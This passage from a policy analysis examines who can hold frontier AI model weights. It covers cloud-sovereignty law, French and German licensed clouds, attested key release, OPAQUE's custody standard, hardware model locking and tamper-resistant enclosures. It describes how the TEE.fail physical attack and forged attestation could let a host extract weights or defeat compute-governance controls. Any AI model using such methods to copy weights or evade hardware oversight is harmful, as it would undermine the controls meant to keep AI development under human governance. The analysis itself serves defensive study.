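Carniaux's answer drew attention well beyond France, and heise online's *Not sovereign* connected it with uncertainty throughout the EU about American cloud services, including Amazon's. But he conceded less than some headlines suggested, because no company under a government's jurisdiction could honestly promise that it would never have to obey a valid order. He confirmed that Microsoft accepts a legal duty to disclose data it can obtain, but his testimony does not settle what happens when Microsoft cannot read the data.

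In May 2026 an inquiry by the National Assembly, the lower house, questioned Microsoft, Google and Amazon together, again under oath. Its rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked whether they would be legally obliged to hand over French data if an American judge upheld a demand after every challenge had failed. Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, cited court challenges and encryption and said the possibility was practically nil. Arnaud David of Amazon called the question hypothetical and said a company can supply only data that it can technically access. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google said his company cooperated with judges in every country where it operated, even if the material it handed over was unusable. Chatelain took Microsoft's and Amazon's failure to say yes or no as a yes.

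She was probably right about the legal duty. Microsoft and Amazon still had a fair point, because obeying may produce nothing useful if customers hold the only keys. The people in the room disagreed mostly about which customers actually held the only keys.

### Rare orders and abstract risk

Defenders of American providers reply that the risk, though real, is small. A criminal warrant needs probable cause, and providers can fight orders. De Bilbao testified that Microsoft promises customers in its contracts to challenge every demand in court, and that it had won a case over an order under the surveillance statute. The Cologne scholars are more pessimistic and write that German companies currently have no legal protection against these orders, because the EU has no data-sharing agreement with the United States. This goes too far, since providers can still appeal to comity. Ramos and colleagues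 point out that the Justice Department acknowledged this before the Supreme Court. A judge would consider how important and specific the request was, where the information originated, whether the authorities could get it another way, and each country's interests.

The companies' latest figures support the claim that disclosure is rare. De Bilbao told the Assemblée nationale that Microsoft had never disclosed data from a European public administration and had disclosed data from a private company once in three years. She did not say where that company was, but she cannot have meant the whole world, because Microsoft reported five such disclosures for the second half of 2024 alone. If she meant Europe, either the disclosure came after Carniaux testified or his assurance was wrong. David repeated Amazon's claim that it had made no disclosures.

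These figures are better evidence about criminal warrants than about intelligence orders. Geraud de Lescazes testified that American rules let Google publish surveillance requests only in wide bands, such as 0 to 500. David said that Amazon's count of zero covered every type of demand, including secret ones. The inquiry's chair, Philippe Latombe, could not see how a company could report an exact number when some demands were secret, and nobody at the hearing resolved the point.

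German authorities and lawyers have also considered whether customers may lawfully use a provider that might one day receive such an order. In January 2022 the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Experten-Gutachten zu U.S.-Überwachungsgesetzen*, a statement by the country's data protection authorities, warned that many arrangements involving American providers could be problematic. That September, an appeal court in Karlsruhe took a more relaxed view in a dispute over hospital software, in which the winning bidder planned to use the Luxembourg subsidiary of an American cloud company. The court held that the hospitals could rely on the bidder's promise to keep the data in Germany and did not have to assume that the subsidiary would obey unlawful instructions from its parent. According to heise online, the lawyers Stefan Hessel, Christina Ziegler-Kiefer and Moritz Schneider likewise argue that an abstract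 risk does not make a provider unreliable without proof of systematic violations of European law. Customers still have to assess the risk, and other experts disagree.

A French Senate bill would have required public bodies to protect all their cloud data from foreign laws. Richard (2025), in *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, reported the view of France's cybersecurity agency that not all of this data interests foreign powers equally, and the Senate's law committee narrowed the bill to sensitive data. That exemption is sensible for a town's parking records, but frontier weights would count as sensitive under any such test.

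### Other countries' orders

Canadian courts have reasoned the same way. The Ontario order against OVHcloud began in April 2024, when Canada's federal police sought subscriber and account data connected with four internet addresses. American orders to parent companies are so effective because a parent can instruct its subsidiaries. A subsidiary has no such power over its parent, but the Ontario court still used the company's Canadian presence to demand data that the French side of the group controlled.

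If that ruling is upheld on judicial review, Greenberg Traurig's second condition, keeping a local subsidiary away from the data, would offer little protection in Canada.

China, India and the EU claim comparable powers. Richard notes that Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services at home and abroad, and that an Indian law requires anyone responsible for processing data to give the state what it needs for purposes such as security and public order. De Bilbao reminded French deputies that a 2023 EU regulation lets an authority in one member state order a cloud provider to produce electronic evidence wherever the data is stored.

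Moving model weights from an American custodian to a French one would therefore replace one home state with another. The safest custodian in this respect would do business in only one country, but it could hardly serve developers and governments from several.

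## The case for local ownership with licensed foreign technology

Supporters of local ownership accept that legal reach follows the company, so they think a European company should run the cloud, and they worry less about who wrote the software. Google or Microsoft can license its cloud software to a French or German company, which then owns the machines, employs the staff and signs the contracts with customers. This goes further than Microsoft's first German cloud, where the trustee controlled access to a service that Microsoft still sold. If an American court orders Microsoft to disclose a file from a licensed cloud, Microsoft can answer that another company holds the file, owns the servers and has the contract with the customer.

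Jean Coumaros, chief executive of the French cloud company Bleu, makes this case in Capgemini Research Institute's *From Policy to Platform* (2026). His customers want protection from hackers and foreign disclosure laws, and they also fear what he calls a "kill switch", a foreign government's decision that stops a provider from serving them. He says this fear has become much more prominent in the past 12 to 18 months. One reason is that in 2025 the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, who was under American sanctions, reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft later said it had never formally suspended service, according to Techzine's *SAP strengthens European digital resilience with cloud alliances*.

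Some French critics want European software too. In a written question to the government, published by the Assemblée nationale, a deputy called "hybrid" offers such as Bleu a more discreet but equally worrying threat. Coumaros replies that nobody can build a cloud from European parts alone. Even the providers that claim the most independence use American or Asian hardware, and many run VMware, which the American company Broadcom owns. He has a product to defend, but he is right about the hardware. It is harder to say whether a cloud that depends on one foreign company for nearly all its software can manage without that company.

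### France's SecNumCloud rules

France has the most detailed rules on local ownership. SecNumCloud is a qualification that ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, gives to individual cloud services. Version 3.2, set out in ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), limits foreign influence in several ways:

- *Head office*: the provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in the EU.
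- *Ownership*: companies based outside the EU may hold at most 24% of the capital or votes each, and 39% together. They may not have a veto or the right to appoint most of the board.
- *Location and staff*: the provider must store and process customers' data in the EU and administer the service from there. Customer support can come from elsewhere, under supervision from within the EU.
- *Access by suppliers*: a foreign supplier must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data. This includes technical records about customers, such as logs and certificates.
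- *Continuity*: a foreign supplier must guarantee that the provider can keep the service running, either with its own skills or with help available from at least two other companies. A supplier that has its own SecNumCloud qualification is exempt.

The rule on suppliers' access should leave an American licensor with no practical ability to obtain the data, so the licensor would have a good answer if an American court ordered it to hand the data over. An engineer who has not passed the provider's background checks can still help with remote repairs, but only through a gateway where a vetted colleague watches in real time and can block any action.

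The ownership rule has a gap, because it limits foreign shareholders but does not stop European ones from doing business abroad. Thales, Capgemini and Orange, the French companies behind the two clouds described below, all operate in the United States. Under the test that Greenberg Traurig's lawyers proposed, these companies' American subsidiaries must therefore have no possession, custody or control of the data in France. Bleu serves only French customers and their subsidiaries in the EU, and Coumaros says that expanding to the United States could expose Bleu to the laws it was designed to avoid. An Ontario court ordered OVHcloud, which also has SecNumCloud qualification, to produce data through its Canadian subsidiary, though the order may not have concerned a qualified service.

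The French state has made it harder for its own departments to avoid the standard. A prime ministerial circular of February 2026, summarised by Mondaq, ranked digital sovereignty second to performance among the state's priorities in buying technology. It defined sovereignty as immunity from foreign laws, the ability to replace a component, and French or European control over key technologies. A cloud that runs licensed American software does well on immunity but much less well on the other two. *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire pour les données* (Boero, 2026) reports that in August the prime minister made SecNumCloud 3.2 compulsory for the state's most sensitive data when it is in a private cloud.

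Demand had been modest before that. Public bodies bought €84 million of cloud services in 2025 through UGAP, a central purchasing organisation. Only €22 million of that went to SecNumCloud-qualified services, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale.

### S3NS and Bleu

S3NS is a joint venture between Google and the French defence and electronics company Thales, which owns the majority. SecNumCloud's ownership limits cap Google's stake, according to Forrester's *S3NS Summit Highlights Sovereignty And Trusted Cloud Progress*. S3NS itself runs a separate Google Cloud region, which Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* describes as a world first.

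ANSSI qualified the service for three years on 17 December 2025. The qualification covers more than twenty services, mostly computing, storage and tools for running customers' own programs. The company had to meet 276 requirements, according to *S3NS & Sovereignty* (Patience, 2026). Thales' *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering* lists insurers, manufacturers, healthcare companies and financial firms among the first customers but does not name them.

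Capgemini and Orange each own half of Bleu. Microsoft licenses Azure to Bleu but owns no part of it, according to the European Commission's review of the venture. The Commission's decision limits Bleu's customers to French organisations that the state has designated operators of vital or essential services. In May 2026, Coumaros named the electricity company EDF, the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation, the bank Crédit Mutuel and Orange as customers, and said none of them used Bleu for everything.

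After assessing more than 400 applications, Orange's business division planned to move 70% of its IT infrastructure to Bleu, which Orange part-owns, but to keep its most sensitive work on its own private cloud, Converge Digest reported. This may reflect limited confidence in Bleu, or it may be because Bleu had passed only the first milestone towards SecNumCloud qualification at the time.

Bleu's qualification has taken longer than planned. The company first aimed for 2025, according to Mobile Europe, and ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering* later gave the first half of 2026. In May 2026 Coumaros called Bleu's environment "ANSSI-certified". Because that is the company's own description, a ministry bound by the new French rule should ask Bleu for ANSSI's formal decision, which S3NS can produce for its own service.

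In the same interview he said that customers could get Microsoft products with functions comparable to those in the public cloud. Five months later, Bleu opened for general use with several dozen services and expected to have about a hundred by the end of the year (Clapaud, 2026, *Le cloud Bleu est là*). Each service may well work as it does in Azure, but customers had to wait for it.

### Delos Cloud

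Germany's version is Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that offers Azure and Office 365 to public bodies. Delos owns the infrastructure, runs the platform and licenses the products, while the German company Arvato Systems supplies operating staff, according to BTW Media's *Delos Cloud GmbH sells hosted capacity that still depends on racks*. SAP also does a lot of business in the United States, so Delos, like the French ventures, relies on separation from American affiliates.

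Delos Cloud (2024) promised its first Azure services for evaluation in the first half of 2025, with more Azure services and Office 365 to follow in the second half. It has fallen behind schedule, and was still preparing its data centres for full service when its second operations centre opened near Leipzig in January 2026. Ministries and state administrations were evaluating the cloud, according to *Delos Cloud*, a page by the reseller SVA.

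Delos also has no certificate comparable to SecNumCloud (cloudmagazin, 2026). Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes cloud security criteria called C5, which cover technical security but not immunity from the CLOUD Act. Delos has promised to meet separate BSI requirements for government cloud platforms. According to european.cloud's *Delos Cloud*, the BSI also monitors and controls the technical data that leaves the system. If this works as described, a public authority could see what the licensed software sends out, and customers would not have to take the operator's word for it.

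### Clouds that the American company still owns

American providers have responded with ring-fenced clouds, such as Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud. Microsoft's *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations* describes a Sovereign Private Cloud, which runs Microsoft's software on local machines and can operate with no outside connection. The announcement also presents Bleu and Delos as independently owned "National Partner Clouds".

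One practical advantage of American ownership is that Amazon's European engineers work for the company that wrote the software, so they should find it easier to understand and repair than an outside licensee would. But they also answer to an American parent company. Local ownership removes that chain of command, though the local owner still depends on an American company to supply the software.

| Cloud | Owner | Operator | Who holds the keys | Source of updates | If the American company must stop |
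|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3NS | Thales, with Google as a minority owner | S3NS | S3NS or the customer; Google must have no access to data | Google | Runs for a time on the version it has licensed |
| Bleu | Capgemini and Orange | Bleu | Bleu or the customer; SecNumCloud would bar Microsoft from access | Microsoft | Should keep running, but without Microsoft's usual updates |
| Delos Cloud | SAP | Delos, with Arvato staff | Probably Delos or the customer | Microsoft | Should keep running without updates in a crisis |
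| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon | Amazon's European staff | Amazon or the customer, depending on the setup | Amazon | Amazon says it can run in isolation, but an order could bind Amazon as owner |
| Microsoft Sovereign Private Cloud | Customer or host owns the machines, Microsoft the software | Customer or its contractor | Usually the customer | Microsoft | A disconnected system can keep running, but without new updates |

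### How an update enters

A licensed cloud needs a steady supply of new code from the company that its owners are trying to keep out. Suppose Google repairs a flaw in the program that keeps one customer's data separate from another's. Under SecNumCloud, the repair has to pass through these steps:

1. The package arrives in an isolated zone, on machines that S3NS operates and that are separate from the rest of its infrastructure.
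2. S3NS checks that the package is authentic and harmless, and can delete it if it is not. The inspection system keeps a log, and auditors must be able to examine its code.
3. S3NS tests the package in a trial environment before installing it for customers. It also keeps a history of earlier versions, so that it can rebuild the system as it was on a given date.
4. Once the new code is running, a second checkpoint inspects outgoing technical data, such as billing records and logs, and can remove anything that would compromise customers' confidentiality.

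The authenticity check is the easiest step and probably the least useful against a government. A digital signature shows that Google sent the package, but Google would also sign a package containing a back door that a court had ordered it to add. Tests are better at catching faults than at catching deliberately hidden functions. SecNumCloud's provisions on independent review call for source-code audits of the security functions in the provider's own software and in finished applications, such as email, but not for a review of everything that a licensor sends.

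As in the German trustee cloud, the check on outgoing data is therefore the better defence against theft. Coumaros says that ANSSI expects Bleu to know about, anticipate and audit every data flow in either direction. This makes some products less useful. Tools that detect cyberattacks, for example, work well because they pool reports from around the world, and a cloud that restricts what it sends out can contribute little to them.

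Inspecting updates also takes time. If an urgent security fix waits in the isolated zone for three days, customers remain exposed during that time. The operator therefore has to weigh the small chance of a hostile update against the risk from ordinary criminals, who are certain to try to exploit the flaw.

### After a cut-off

SKEMA Publika (2026), a French business school's think tank, argues that this kind of dependence is easy to miss because it lies in the software that manages and secures other systems. An organisation can keep its data in Europe and control who can access it, but still depend on tools whose updates and inner workings it does not control.

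If the US government ordered Google or Microsoft to stop supplying a licensed cloud, customers might notice nothing on the first day, because the servers would be in Europe, the staff would still come to work and the installed software would still run. The danger would grow as the vendor kept patching flaws for its other customers. Attackers routinely compare the old and new versions of a program to find what a patch changed, so each patch the licensed cloud didn't receive could show them a way into it.

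The operator could disconnect parts of the system from the internet or switch off the functions most at risk. To repair flaws itself, it would need the source code, the legal right to change it and engineers who understood it. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the right to use them if a court forced it to suspend services. That would help with the code and the legal rights. Engineers would be harder to find, since most people who know Azure's code well work for Microsoft.

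Nobody can reliably predict how long a cloud cut off from updates would stay safe, because that depends on which flaws are discovered. The French software company Abilian, which scores clouds for sovereignty, judged that S3NS could operate temporarily on its licensed version while looking for alternatives, but that its dependence on Google's technology limited its autonomy. It did not rate Bleu as fully autonomous either. european.cloud calls Delos "fully autonomous" because it would keep working without updates in a crisis, though a cloud can become unsafe while it is still working.

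S3NS's daily work tests whether French staff can operate Google's software. It provides little evidence of how the cloud would fare during a year without Google's fixes, because Google still supplies them. SecNumCloud requires providers to test their continuity plans, but an operator could hardly withhold security fixes from its customers for an experiment. A fair test would require disconnecting a separate copy of the cloud from Google for a long period and hiring a team to attack it.

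The French authorities' documents offer more assurance about disclosure than about continued supply. ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025) attests that S3NS offers protection from non-European law, but it does not mention a cut-off. In ANSSI's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026), director general Vincent Strubel lists technological cut-off and the reach of foreign law as separate risks. A government answer published by the Assemblée nationale says that qualified clouds ensure the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, and that customers can move to another provider. The ability to move matters in a cut-off, but a ministry that has built its systems around Microsoft's products would need time to do so, and the other providers might face the same order.

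SecNumCloud's continuity rule covers supply, and a foreign supplier has to satisfy it, but the rule sets no minimum period for operating without new software. It also fits some suppliers better than others. A provider can usually find two companies to maintain its cooling system, but only Google develops Google Cloud, so S3NS must rely on its own skills. Those are probably enough to operate the software but may not be enough to develop it.

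Sanctions against a whole country would be an extreme step, and American companies would lose a great deal of business. A European buyer could reasonably decide that the risk is small and that a few months of continued service would be enough to arrange a replacement. Banks increasingly approach Bleu about a backup, according to Coumaros. They are content with American clouds for daily work but need to show regulators that they could cope without them. Moving from Azure to Bleu would be easier than moving to an unrelated system, but Bleu would be a poor backup if the same order stopped Microsoft from supplying both Azure and Bleu.

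### OpenAI for Germany

AI models have been slow to reach these clouds. In March 2026, the foundations of Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI models, were still on S3NS's 18-month roadmap. Coumaros says Bleu can offer language models safely only if they run inside its own cloud and Bleu fully controls what goes in and comes out. Otherwise, customers' sensitive data might leave Europe or help to train someone else's model.

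The most direct link between a licensed cloud and frontier models is OpenAI for Germany, a planned service for the German public sector. ITdaily's *SAP and OpenAI to Launch Sovereign AI Service for German Public Sector* reported that it would launch in 2026 on Delos Cloud, using Azure technology. It is unclear whether the service has opened. An undated SAP page says only that the company's services for the German public sector "will be available soon" on Delos. Such plans can fall through, as when Germany withdrew from a separate project with SAP and the French AI developer Mistral (Gerke, *Rahmenvertrag vom Tisch*, 2026).

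The choice of Delos as host also does not settle where the weights would be or who could read them. Delos could run the models on its own chips, which would require a copy of the weights in its data centres. Or it could host only the application that civil servants use and forward their questions to models elsewhere. OpenAI would then not have to share its weights with Delos, but the questions would leave the protected cloud, which would defeat much of the purpose of using one.

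If the models ran on Delos's chips, a German-owned company would become a custodian of frontier weights. In an ordinary data centre, administrators with enough access can read a running program's memory, so some of Delos's or Arvato's staff might be able to copy the weights unless OpenAI added technical protection.

SecNumCloud and similar rules were written to protect customers' data from a foreign supplier, but a supplier whose model weights are held by a local operator would need protection from that operator and the host state. A German authority with the right legal powers could seize the servers, and a US government that considered the weights a strategic asset might not let OpenAI send them abroad.

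Local ownership would still give Germany more control than an ordinary subscription, because Delos could store and run the model and could stop its own copy. OpenAI would presumably keep the right to update and release the model. After a cut-off, the weights would be easier to keep using than the cloud around them, because they don't need monthly patches to keep working. German ministries could use the model for as long as Delos kept the surrounding software secure and the chips working, though within a year it would probably be well behind the frontier.

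## The case for encryption and secure hardware in place of a trusted custodian

If OpenAI's models ran on Delos Cloud's chips in Germany, some administrators there might be able to copy the weights. Hiring a trustee to supervise them would only shift the risk to the trustee, because an attacker could bribe it and a court could give it orders. Supporters of secure hardware would instead keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside chips that can show what they are running. Nobody at the data centre could then read the weights, so OpenAI would not need to trust the people who work there.

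Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that ordinary encryption cannot protect a model while it is running, because the calculations need direct access to the weights' values. Confidential computing addresses this by running the program in a protected part of the machine, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypting whatever the processor writes to main memory. An operator who inspects that memory should find only scrambled data.

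Companies already sell this technology, mostly to protect customers' data. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the Canadian AI developer Cohere uses it to keep customers' prompts private from both Cohere and the cloud provider. Protecting a developer's weights from the customer's data centre requires much the same hardware.

### How the key reaches the chip

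Suppose OpenAI sends Delos an encrypted model. Under the procedure in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the two companies would do roughly the following:

1. OpenAI builds and signs the software that will run the model, encrypts the weights and writes a policy for releasing the key. It puts the key and the policy in a key service.
2. Delos configures the server, switches on the chips' protected mode and starts OpenAI's software in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the rest of the server.
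3. A verification program sends the machine a fresh random number. The machine returns an attestation, a signed report on its processor, AI chips, firmware and software, which incorporates that number. An old report would contain the wrong number, so nobody can reuse one.
4. The verifier compares the report with the approved values. It rejects unexpected software or firmware, disabled security features and revoked certificates.
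5. If everything matches, the key service sends the key into the protected machine over a secure channel.
6. The machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins to answer requests.

The report identifies software by a measurement, a short cryptographic fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. If an administrator at Delos added a line to save the weights to disk, the fingerprint would change and the program would not receive the key. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* also advises developers to leave out unnecessary software and disable interactive administrator access. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* says the system must refuse by default when any evidence fails to match.

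This could also strengthen Delos's legal position, because the defence that a provider does not hold the key would then cover a model in use as well as stored files.

### Who could still receive an order

Delos's administrators no longer need to be honest, but the arrangement still depends on four parties that a government could compel.

| Party | What it controls | To obtain the weights, a government could order it to | To stop the model, a government could order it to |
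|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The certificates that identify genuine chips, and their firmware | Certify a false chip or sign firmware that leaks secrets | Revoke certificates |
| Key service | The key and the decision to release it | Hand over the key | Withhold the key |
| Software signer | The list of approved programs | Approve a program that exports the weights | Withdraw approval |
| Machine operator | The building, the power and the hardware | Let officials examine or attack the machine | Switch it off |

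In the German example, the chip maker and the software signer are American companies, while the operator and the building are under German jurisdiction. The US government would hardly need to tamper with chips to obtain OpenAI's weights, since it could demand them from OpenAI directly. American control over certificates and approvals is more useful for stopping the model from running in Germany. The German government can easily switch the machine off, but to get a readable copy of the weights it has to obtain the key or defeat the hardware.

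Much therefore depends on where the key service is and who runs it. If OpenAI ran it in California, the US government could order the company to withhold the key the next time the server restarted. Nvidia's procedure uses a key service on the premises, presumably Delos's in this case, where German police could seize it. Either way, whoever guards the key that decrypts the whole model is a custodian in much the same sense as T-Systems was in Microsoft's German cloud. A short key is easier to guard than a data centre, though, and several states could each hold a share of it.

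An order to the chip maker would be the most drastic kind. The company would have to create a false certificate or harmful firmware, and it is unclear whether American courts can require such work, as Apple's dispute over the locked iPhone showed. But every customer relies on the same few chip makers, so one false certificate might deceive any key service that accepted that maker's chips.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

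In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this kind of custody. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, writes that the standard responds to demand from customers, who are asking AI developers to install valuable models on infrastructure that the customers control, including sovereign clouds. Once the weights leave the developer's data centre, the developer has a contract but no technical means of enforcing it.

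In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains a design that uses a manifest, a small file that identifies a particular set of weights and lists the software and hardware evidence a machine must present to unlock them. The developer and a custodian both sign the manifest, and the custodian runs the key service, so the design keeps a custodian but gives it a narrower job.

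An attacker might write a lenient manifest and sign it with his own keys, so the key service accepts only a manifest that it has recorded in advance. He might also forward a genuine report from someone else's approved machine. The approved machine therefore includes a temporary public key in its report, and the key service uses it to encrypt the model's key so that only that machine can decrypt it.

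The permission also expires, and a machine that misses a scheduled renewal must stop serving the model and erase the key. This gives the developer or the custodian a continuing power to stop the model, which a contract alone could not guarantee. But German ministries could no longer count on using their copy after an American cut-off. The model would stop at the next missed renewal, unless the key service's operator was outside American reach and willing to continue.

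Siddique acknowledges that the standard has not reached version 1.0 and that an approved measurement establishes only which program is running. Someone still has to review that program, because if it has an approved function for exporting weights, it could export them. Cohere plans to publish the software behind Model Vault so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't leak data, which is a sensible response to the same problem. Siddique also warns that OPAQUE's Python code can record that a key has expired but cannot by itself guarantee that a real server has erased the key from memory.

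The 91 public tests all passed, but they are limited evidence because they use synthetic certificates and leave out the cryptographic checks on AI chips. Siddique's own demonstration released a placeholder key for the approved software and refused it for an altered version, but it did not load a model or use protected hardware. OPAQUE says it separately ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. That is better evidence that the procedure works on real machines, but those machines were in guarded buildings, and the buildings' owners were not trying to break into them.

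Pogorelec points to a more serious limit. A key service cannot tell a chip's signature from one made by an attacker who has extracted the chip's signing key. OPAQUE acknowledges this and refers readers to the research on physical attacks.

### Locks that begin in training

Attested key release protects weights after the developer has encrypted them. The developer still has the unencrypted original, so this method does not restrain the developer. Model locking would start before the weights are encrypted.

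*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes hardware-enforced encryption of model weights among the tools that governments could use to halt dangerous AI development. AI chips would encrypt the weights during training and block any unencrypted transfer off the chip. Researchers could train and test the model on those chips but could not deploy it elsewhere until an outside body granted a decryption key. That body might be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators, and the rules could require several parties to approve each release.

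The outside body would control copying and release, while the developer could still run and update the model on its own machines. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that the developer could therefore misuse the model internally. If the model can do AI research or find software flaws, the developer could do a lot of harm without releasing it. The law would also have to require developers to use locking chips for large training runs, because a developer that trained on ordinary chips would have a readable weights file.

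Computer scientists use the same name for a different technique that makes a stolen model work badly without a secret key. *LLA* (2025) describes a version for language models that rearranges values inside the model so that only a modified chip with the right key produces good results. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a survey of protections for image models, found relatively few such methods and judged them much less developed than methods for proving ownership after a theft. Methods that require a key could make theft less rewarding, but they place no new restraint on an owner who sets the key.

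A simpler kind of lock encrypts the weights for specific chips. Each approved chip has a private key that should never leave it. The developer can encrypt the weights once with a short key, then encrypt a copy of that key with each chip's matching public key. This avoids encrypting a terabyte of weights again for every chip.

Such a chip can start without permission from a key service, so a government cannot cut off access by ordering a key service to refuse. But permission is hard to withdraw, and whoever holds the short key must approve a replacement when a chip breaks. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that the method could also help establish where a model can run, because anyone who knows where the permitted chips are knows every possible location. They doubt that this would survive physical attacks, though, unless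 manufacturers made the chips much harder to tamper with. Anyone who extracted one private key could produce a readable copy of the model, which could then run anywhere.

### What happened when researchers had the machine

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. It defeats Intel's SGX and TDX protections and AMD's SEV-SNP using equipment that cost less than $1,000, CyberInsider reported. TEE.fail works on current servers, whereas WireTap and Battering RAM, two earlier attacks that autumn, worked only on servers with an older type of memory. Intel (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors among those the research covers.

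Nvidia's AI chips are affected indirectly, because their confidential mode relies on a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. The researchers showed that breaking this protection also breaks the AI chip's attestation, according to SecurityWeek. This is probably the most damaging result for model weights, because an attacker who can forge attestation reports might get a key service to send the model's key to an unprotected machine.

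The attack requires both physical access to the server and a compromised operating system (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). When the researchers published the attack, there was no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory.

Intel and AMD both responded that they do not promise protection against physical attacks. According to The Hacker News (2025), AMD said it had no plans to provide a fix. The researchers recommended software countermeasures but expected them to be expensive. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defences, traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way current processors encrypt memory and concludes that a real fix requires hardware changes. Servers already in use will therefore stay vulnerable even if their operators install updates promptly.

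Some attacks require only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports one that extracts the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. A cautious developer can refuse to release keys to Milan, which dates from 2021, but TEE.fail attacks the newer processors that would replace it.

### When the suspect owns the building

The chip makers' position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer. A bank that rents servers from Amazon worries mainly about hackers, other customers and perhaps a dishonest administrator working remotely. Amazon's guards keep strangers away from the hardware, and Amazon has little to gain from breaking into its own machines to read one bank's files. *TEE Anchor* also points out that guarded data centres resist physical attacks better than machines elsewhere.

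Custody of frontier weights often gives control of physical security to the party suspected of wanting to steal them. If OpenAI fears that the German state might take its model, a fence around Delos's data centre would shield the attackers from interruption. They could work for months, practise on identical servers and hire specialists. An attack that costs $1,000 in equipment would be trivial for them, and revoking the chip's certificate afterwards would not undo the theft.

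The same applies to a government that wants to check an American developer. The developer owns or rents the building, configures the servers and employs the engineers who know them best. Even a model trained on locking chips would be only as secure as those chips' defenses against their owner.

*TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse machines as extra protection against physical attacks. This may help a company that trusts its cloud provider, but it reintroduces a trusted institution, and the system's appeal was that it didn't need one.

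Tamper-resistant enclosures would address the problem more directly. One proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts an AI chip in a sealed box with a small supervising processor. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer and can prove that the chip has kept to agreed limits. If someone opens the box, the device disables or destroys the chip. For custody, the processor could also block weights from leaving unencrypted.

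An enclosure would turn a cheap and possibly unnoticed theft into one that risks destroying the hardware and alerting the other side. To stop attacks like TEE.fail, though, it would have to cover the server's main processor and memory as well as the AI chip, and it could not stop the owner from turning off the power. Each side would also have to trust whoever manufactures the enclosures and signs their updates, and a government might compel that party too. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend publishing the design so that every side can check it, but that would not show that a particular enclosure matches the design.

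Scher and Thiergart gave these measures rough feasibility ratings. "High" means they knew of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means some invention is needed, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. The time estimates include putting the measure into practice.

| Measure | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environments on AI chips | Medium | 1–4 years |
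| Tamper-evident chips, using seals or cameras, for example | High | 1–5 years |
| Chips that stop working after tampering | Medium | 1–5 years |
| FlexHEG enclosures | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Keeping weights in the data centre that trained them | Medium | 1–5 years |

These estimates assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. That will is absent today, so the estimated periods have not really begun. Scher and Thiergart also have low confidence in most of the estimates. They warned that existing chips might not withstand a well-resourced state, and attacks published since then make the lower end of the range for trusted execution environments look optimistic. Al Ramiah and colleagues give model locking one to five years and credit the survey, but the figure seems to come from its entry on keeping weights in one data centre.

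Seals and cameras are the best-rated measure in the table and also the least ambitious. They only reveal tampering, so somebody has to respond, and they work best where inspectors can visit. Scher and Thiergart think access for inspectors can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

### Proof of retention

A custodian may also hold a model without running it, for example as an encrypted backup in case a government cuts off access to the original. Years might pass before anyone needed the file, and a custodian that had lost it would have little reason to say so. A proof of retention lets an outsider check, without receiving a copy, that the custodian still has the file.

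In the simplest version, the developer prepares the checks before handing over the encrypted file. For each check, it picks a secret random number, combines the number with the file and calculates a fingerprint of the result. A year later it sends the custodian one of the numbers, each of which works only once, and asks for the fingerprint. The custodian could not have calculated the answer in advance, so it needs the whole file to reply correctly.

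Reading a terabyte for every check is slow, so a checker can divide the file into blocks and test a random sample. If the custodian has lost a fraction *f* of the blocks, testing *k* blocks will detect the loss with a probability of about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. With 1% of the blocks missing, testing 460 blocks detects the loss 99% of the time. Testing that many would almost certainly not detect the loss of a single block among a million. Engineers therefore add redundant data to the file first, so that its owner can rebuild it when a small part is missing.

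A custodian could secretly copy the file, sell the copy, and still pass every check. It could also pass while keeping the file in another country and fetching it when a question arrived, although a strict time limit would make this harder. The check does not test whether anyone still has the decryption key, whether the model in the file works, or whether it is the version the developer currently uses.

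Attestation could help show whether a custodian's backup matches the model a developer is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a trusted execution environment could fingerprint the weights it is running, to confirm that a developer deploys the same model that evaluators tested. A custodian could compare that fingerprint with one recorded when the developer made the backup. The comparison would cover only participating machines, and neither method can rule out another copy on an undeclared machine.

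## The case for shared custody by several governments

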